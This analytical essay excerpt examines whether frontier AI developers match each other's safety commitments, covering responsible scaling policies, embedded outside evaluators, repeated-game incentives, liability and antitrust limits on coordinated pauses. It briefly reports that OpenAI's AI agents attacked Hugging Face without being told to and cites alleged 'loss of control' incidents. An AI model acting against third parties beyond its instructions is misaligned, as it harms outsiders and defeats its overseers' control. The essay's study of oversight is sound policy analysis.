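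Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

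An appendix to the new policy makes some of Anthropic's conduct depend on what its competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI had already added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In the table, a highly capable model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Company | Condition | Response | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Neither |
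| **Anthropic** | All competitors that have or will soon have such models can make that argument | Meet or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can | Upward |
| **Anthropic** | A competitor adopts a significantly better measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | Upward |
| **OpenAI** | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly adjust its own requirements | Downward |

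The second commitment in Anthropic's appendix applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. The strictest threshold rule for groups works the same way. The appendix contains no explicit threat, and Anthropic would be free to relax but not bound to. The policy also separately lists protections that Anthropic expects to keep whatever others do. A rival therefore cannot tell how much Anthropic would relax if the rival were careless. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

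OpenAI's clause allows downward matching, within limits. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The clause is a weak threat, though, because OpenAI says only that it "may" respond, and a company that relaxes its rules only where this adds little risk is adapting to its competitors more than punishing them.

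Companies can also stop work on their own. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. A company that pauses because its own systems have misbehaved is being cautious but not reciprocating. It would have paused whatever its rivals did, so rivals cannot influence the pause by being more or less careful.

### A pledge and its partial match

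The clearest recent case of upward matching began in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that developers had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

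Both companies then announced work with outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work with employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI agreed to different terms with each. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, using details from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

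| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **Publication** | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

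Apollo also needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent confirmation before it can publish anything it learned from talking to employees. If OpenAI refuses to give a statement, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

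OpenAI's conduct therefore looks like a partial match, but it is hard to say how much of it was a response to Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under pressure, and California sued OpenAI the same week the company named its assessors. OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to independent assessments. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

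Anthropic's own commitment was also unconditional, since it did not threaten to send METR away if OpenAI failed to follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) offers a different explanation of why companies copy safeguards. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures. If he is right, rivals adopt the practice because it helps them hire people, which makes the extra safety a by-product benefit. That benefit would last only as long as job-seekers cared about the practice.

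### Whether one round could decide everything

Developers choose their safeguards repeatedly. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and the policy went through five versions between February and July 2026. Each new model gives rivals a chance to respond to the previous one.

But a single round may matter more than all the others. Amodei believes that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a company that got far enough ahead this way might never lose its lead. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". A company that believes this has a reason to cut corners before the decisive round, even if no round is actually decisive.

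The best reply is that nobody knows when the last round will come, so backward induction has no starting point. Suppose companies choose their safeguards every four months and believe there is a one-in-three chance each year that somebody wins for good. The chance of another round is then about 0.87, far above the 1/3 that tit for tat needs in the running example.

This reply works only if the rounds matter about equally. At δ = 0.87, a company can expect about seven more rounds, so it would lose about 14 points if all future cooperation ended. If the final winner gets 1,000 points, cutting corners is worthwhile once it raises the company's chance of winning by about one and a half percentage points. The short race models have the same problem.

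A limit on how fast developers may improve their models could make the rounds more equal, because no company could pull far ahead in a single round. Amodei's November essay lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

### Whether the companies prefer shared caution

Anthropic's policy describes a social dilemma almost exactly. In it, the company recommends protections for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. This implies that Anthropic would prefer everyone to be careful but wants to avoid being careful alone. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September proposal.

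Endorsing a proposal is easy, however, and Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Rushing together may also serve the companies' own interests better than being safe together. In the long race model, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones unless the setback risk is above one half. Much of the damage from an accident would fall on people outside the companies, who are not players in the game.

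Liability can make a company pay for more of that damage. California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has yet to rule. If such cases succeed, mutual haste will become more expensive.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), name five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four are gaining more from shared caution (a higher R), losing less by being cautious alone (a higher S), gaining less by exploiting others' caution (a lower T), and suffering more when everybody rushes (a lower P). Liability lowers T and P. If it brings T below R and P below S, caution becomes the best choice whatever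 rivals do, and the companies no longer need to match each other. If T falls below R but P stays above S, a company still does best to rush when its rivals rush.

### Whether rivals can see enough

A company can examine a rival's released model and read its public reports, but it cannot see how the rival trains its models or uses them internally. Anthropic acknowledges in its appendix that in many cases it will not know whether the conditions for its commitments apply. Anthropic also warns in the policy that developers may disagree about what counts as good protection. Even a company with full access might therefore mistake a rival's different method for a weaker one.

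Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators could examine this information and publish only their conclusions. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

So far, evaluators have seen only part of what they need to see. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They spent six days there in total, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Under the November agreements, Apollo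 can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and Transluce can use only approved models, documents and staff. Both companies also choose their own evaluators.

Even so, evaluators don't have to catch every defection. In the running example at δ = 0.9, tit for tat deters defection if players notice at least 37% of defections. Copying can also work when defections are discovered late. With the same one-in-three chance each year that somebody wins for good, it would deter a defection that came to light within about 2.7 years. These figures again assume that all rounds matter equally.

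A shared verdict also matters, because two companies that rely on private impressions can each believe that the other stopped cooperating first, as two players can after a misreading. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to judge them by the same standard. It would need similar access at both, but OpenAI has said that METR's work there will be narrower than METR had proposed.

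Accident reports can provide some of the same information. After OpenAI's incident, other developers admitted to similar ones. Amodei said these included less severe incidents at Anthropic, and he urged every developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. But an accident is a noisy sign of how careful a company was. If rivals retaliated after every report, companies would also have less reason to report accidents.

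### Whether answering in kind punishes the right company

Retaliation in the donation game takes a benefit away from the defector, but an AI company that retaliates by dropping its safeguards may take very little from a careless rival. It can win back some customers, but in a short race the rival keeps its lead. The retaliating company also exposes the public to a second unsafe developer, and it may harm careful companies uninvolved in the dispute.

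This makes the threat hard to believe. A company that thinks its safeguards prevent a catastrophe has good reason to keep them even after a rival drops its own. OpenAI's limits on its own clause show the difficulty. If OpenAI adjusts its requirements only when this adds no meaningful risk, its rivals may face stronger competition but have little else to fear.

Threatening to match a rival's cuts to safety might deter the rival, because it also fears the extra danger. If two careless developers are much more likely than one to cause a disaster that would ruin both, matching hurts the developer that cut first. But each must believe that the other would really take that risk, and a mistake about the other's safeguards could start a round of cuts by accident. The people whom a disaster would harm would have no say in the matter.

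Penalties that leave safeguards in place, like the sanctions in the race models, avoid this problem. A company could stop sharing research with a careless rival or publicise an evaluator's criticism of it. Job-seekers could refuse to work for the rival, which is Amodei's mechanism in reverse. These penalties also fall only on the careless company, unlike a general loosening of safeguards.

As with fines in a public goods game, each company may leave it to others to impose penalties. This is less of a problem for applicants and customers if they prefer a careful company for their own reasons. Nobody has shown that such penalties are large enough to outweigh the gains from getting ahead, and the penalties would do little to deter a company that expected to win the whole contest.

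### Whether there are few enough companies

Romero argues that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the most advanced AI development. If he is right, each can usually tell which rival it is responding to, and the problem is close to the two-player game. He was writing in autumn 2026, and a third company could catch up.

Anthropic's policy commits it to matching careful competitors, and this commitment applies to every company that has or will soon have a highly capable model, rather than to a single rival. The more such companies there are, the more likely that at least one is careless or that its conduct is unclear. Chinese developers add a political difficulty. Romero quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. A developer that believes this will see a request for caution as hostile.

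Two leaders could still match each other and ignore companies that are far behind, much as three members of a four-player group can keep contributing despite one permanent defector. But their restraint would give the others time to catch up, and each leader would have to decide when a third company had become too close to ignore. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead has a similar limit, because it ends once the company no longer believes its lead is significant.

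Blame can be unclear even with only a few companies. A safety failure may begin with a combination of one company's model, another's software and a customer's careless instructions. In such cases, an investigator who can establish what happened helps more than having fewer competitors.

### Agreements, antitrust and law

Companies could agree in advance on what each will do, rather than hope that rivals will match each other. Amodei wants developers in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

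American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so a pact to delay new models could be illegal. Concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. A company that independently decides to match a rival ordinarily breaks no law, so a published conditional policy is easier to defend than a joint pact, although a court might treat public signals between competitors as evidence of a hidden agreement. Companies that jointly punished a rival by refusing to deal with it could also face a claim of unlawful boycott.

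*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four ways to organise pauses when a model proves to have dangerous capabilities:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

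The arrangement with a single auditor reverses downward matching. If one company's model is dangerous, every company stops, so a rival's failure leads to more caution instead of less. But careful companies must then stop because of a failure that was not theirs, and a company that is behind may welcome a pause that holds back the leader. The arrangement also raises the antitrust problem, because the developers must agree to stop together.

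If the law requires safety measures, developers don't need to agree on them. The five principles in Amodei's November essay are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits, and pacing the development of the most advanced AI. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time to pass, and that he expects embedded evaluators to improve this process.

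In December, Mowshowitz supported much of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubted that required reports and audits would have enough force. Companies could meet the wording of a reporting rule while avoiding its purpose. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework written for California's AI law and a separate policy of its own. A rule with real penalties would bind a company even when its rivals broke it, which matching cannot do. A weaker rule could still help matching work by giving every developer the same verified information about the others.
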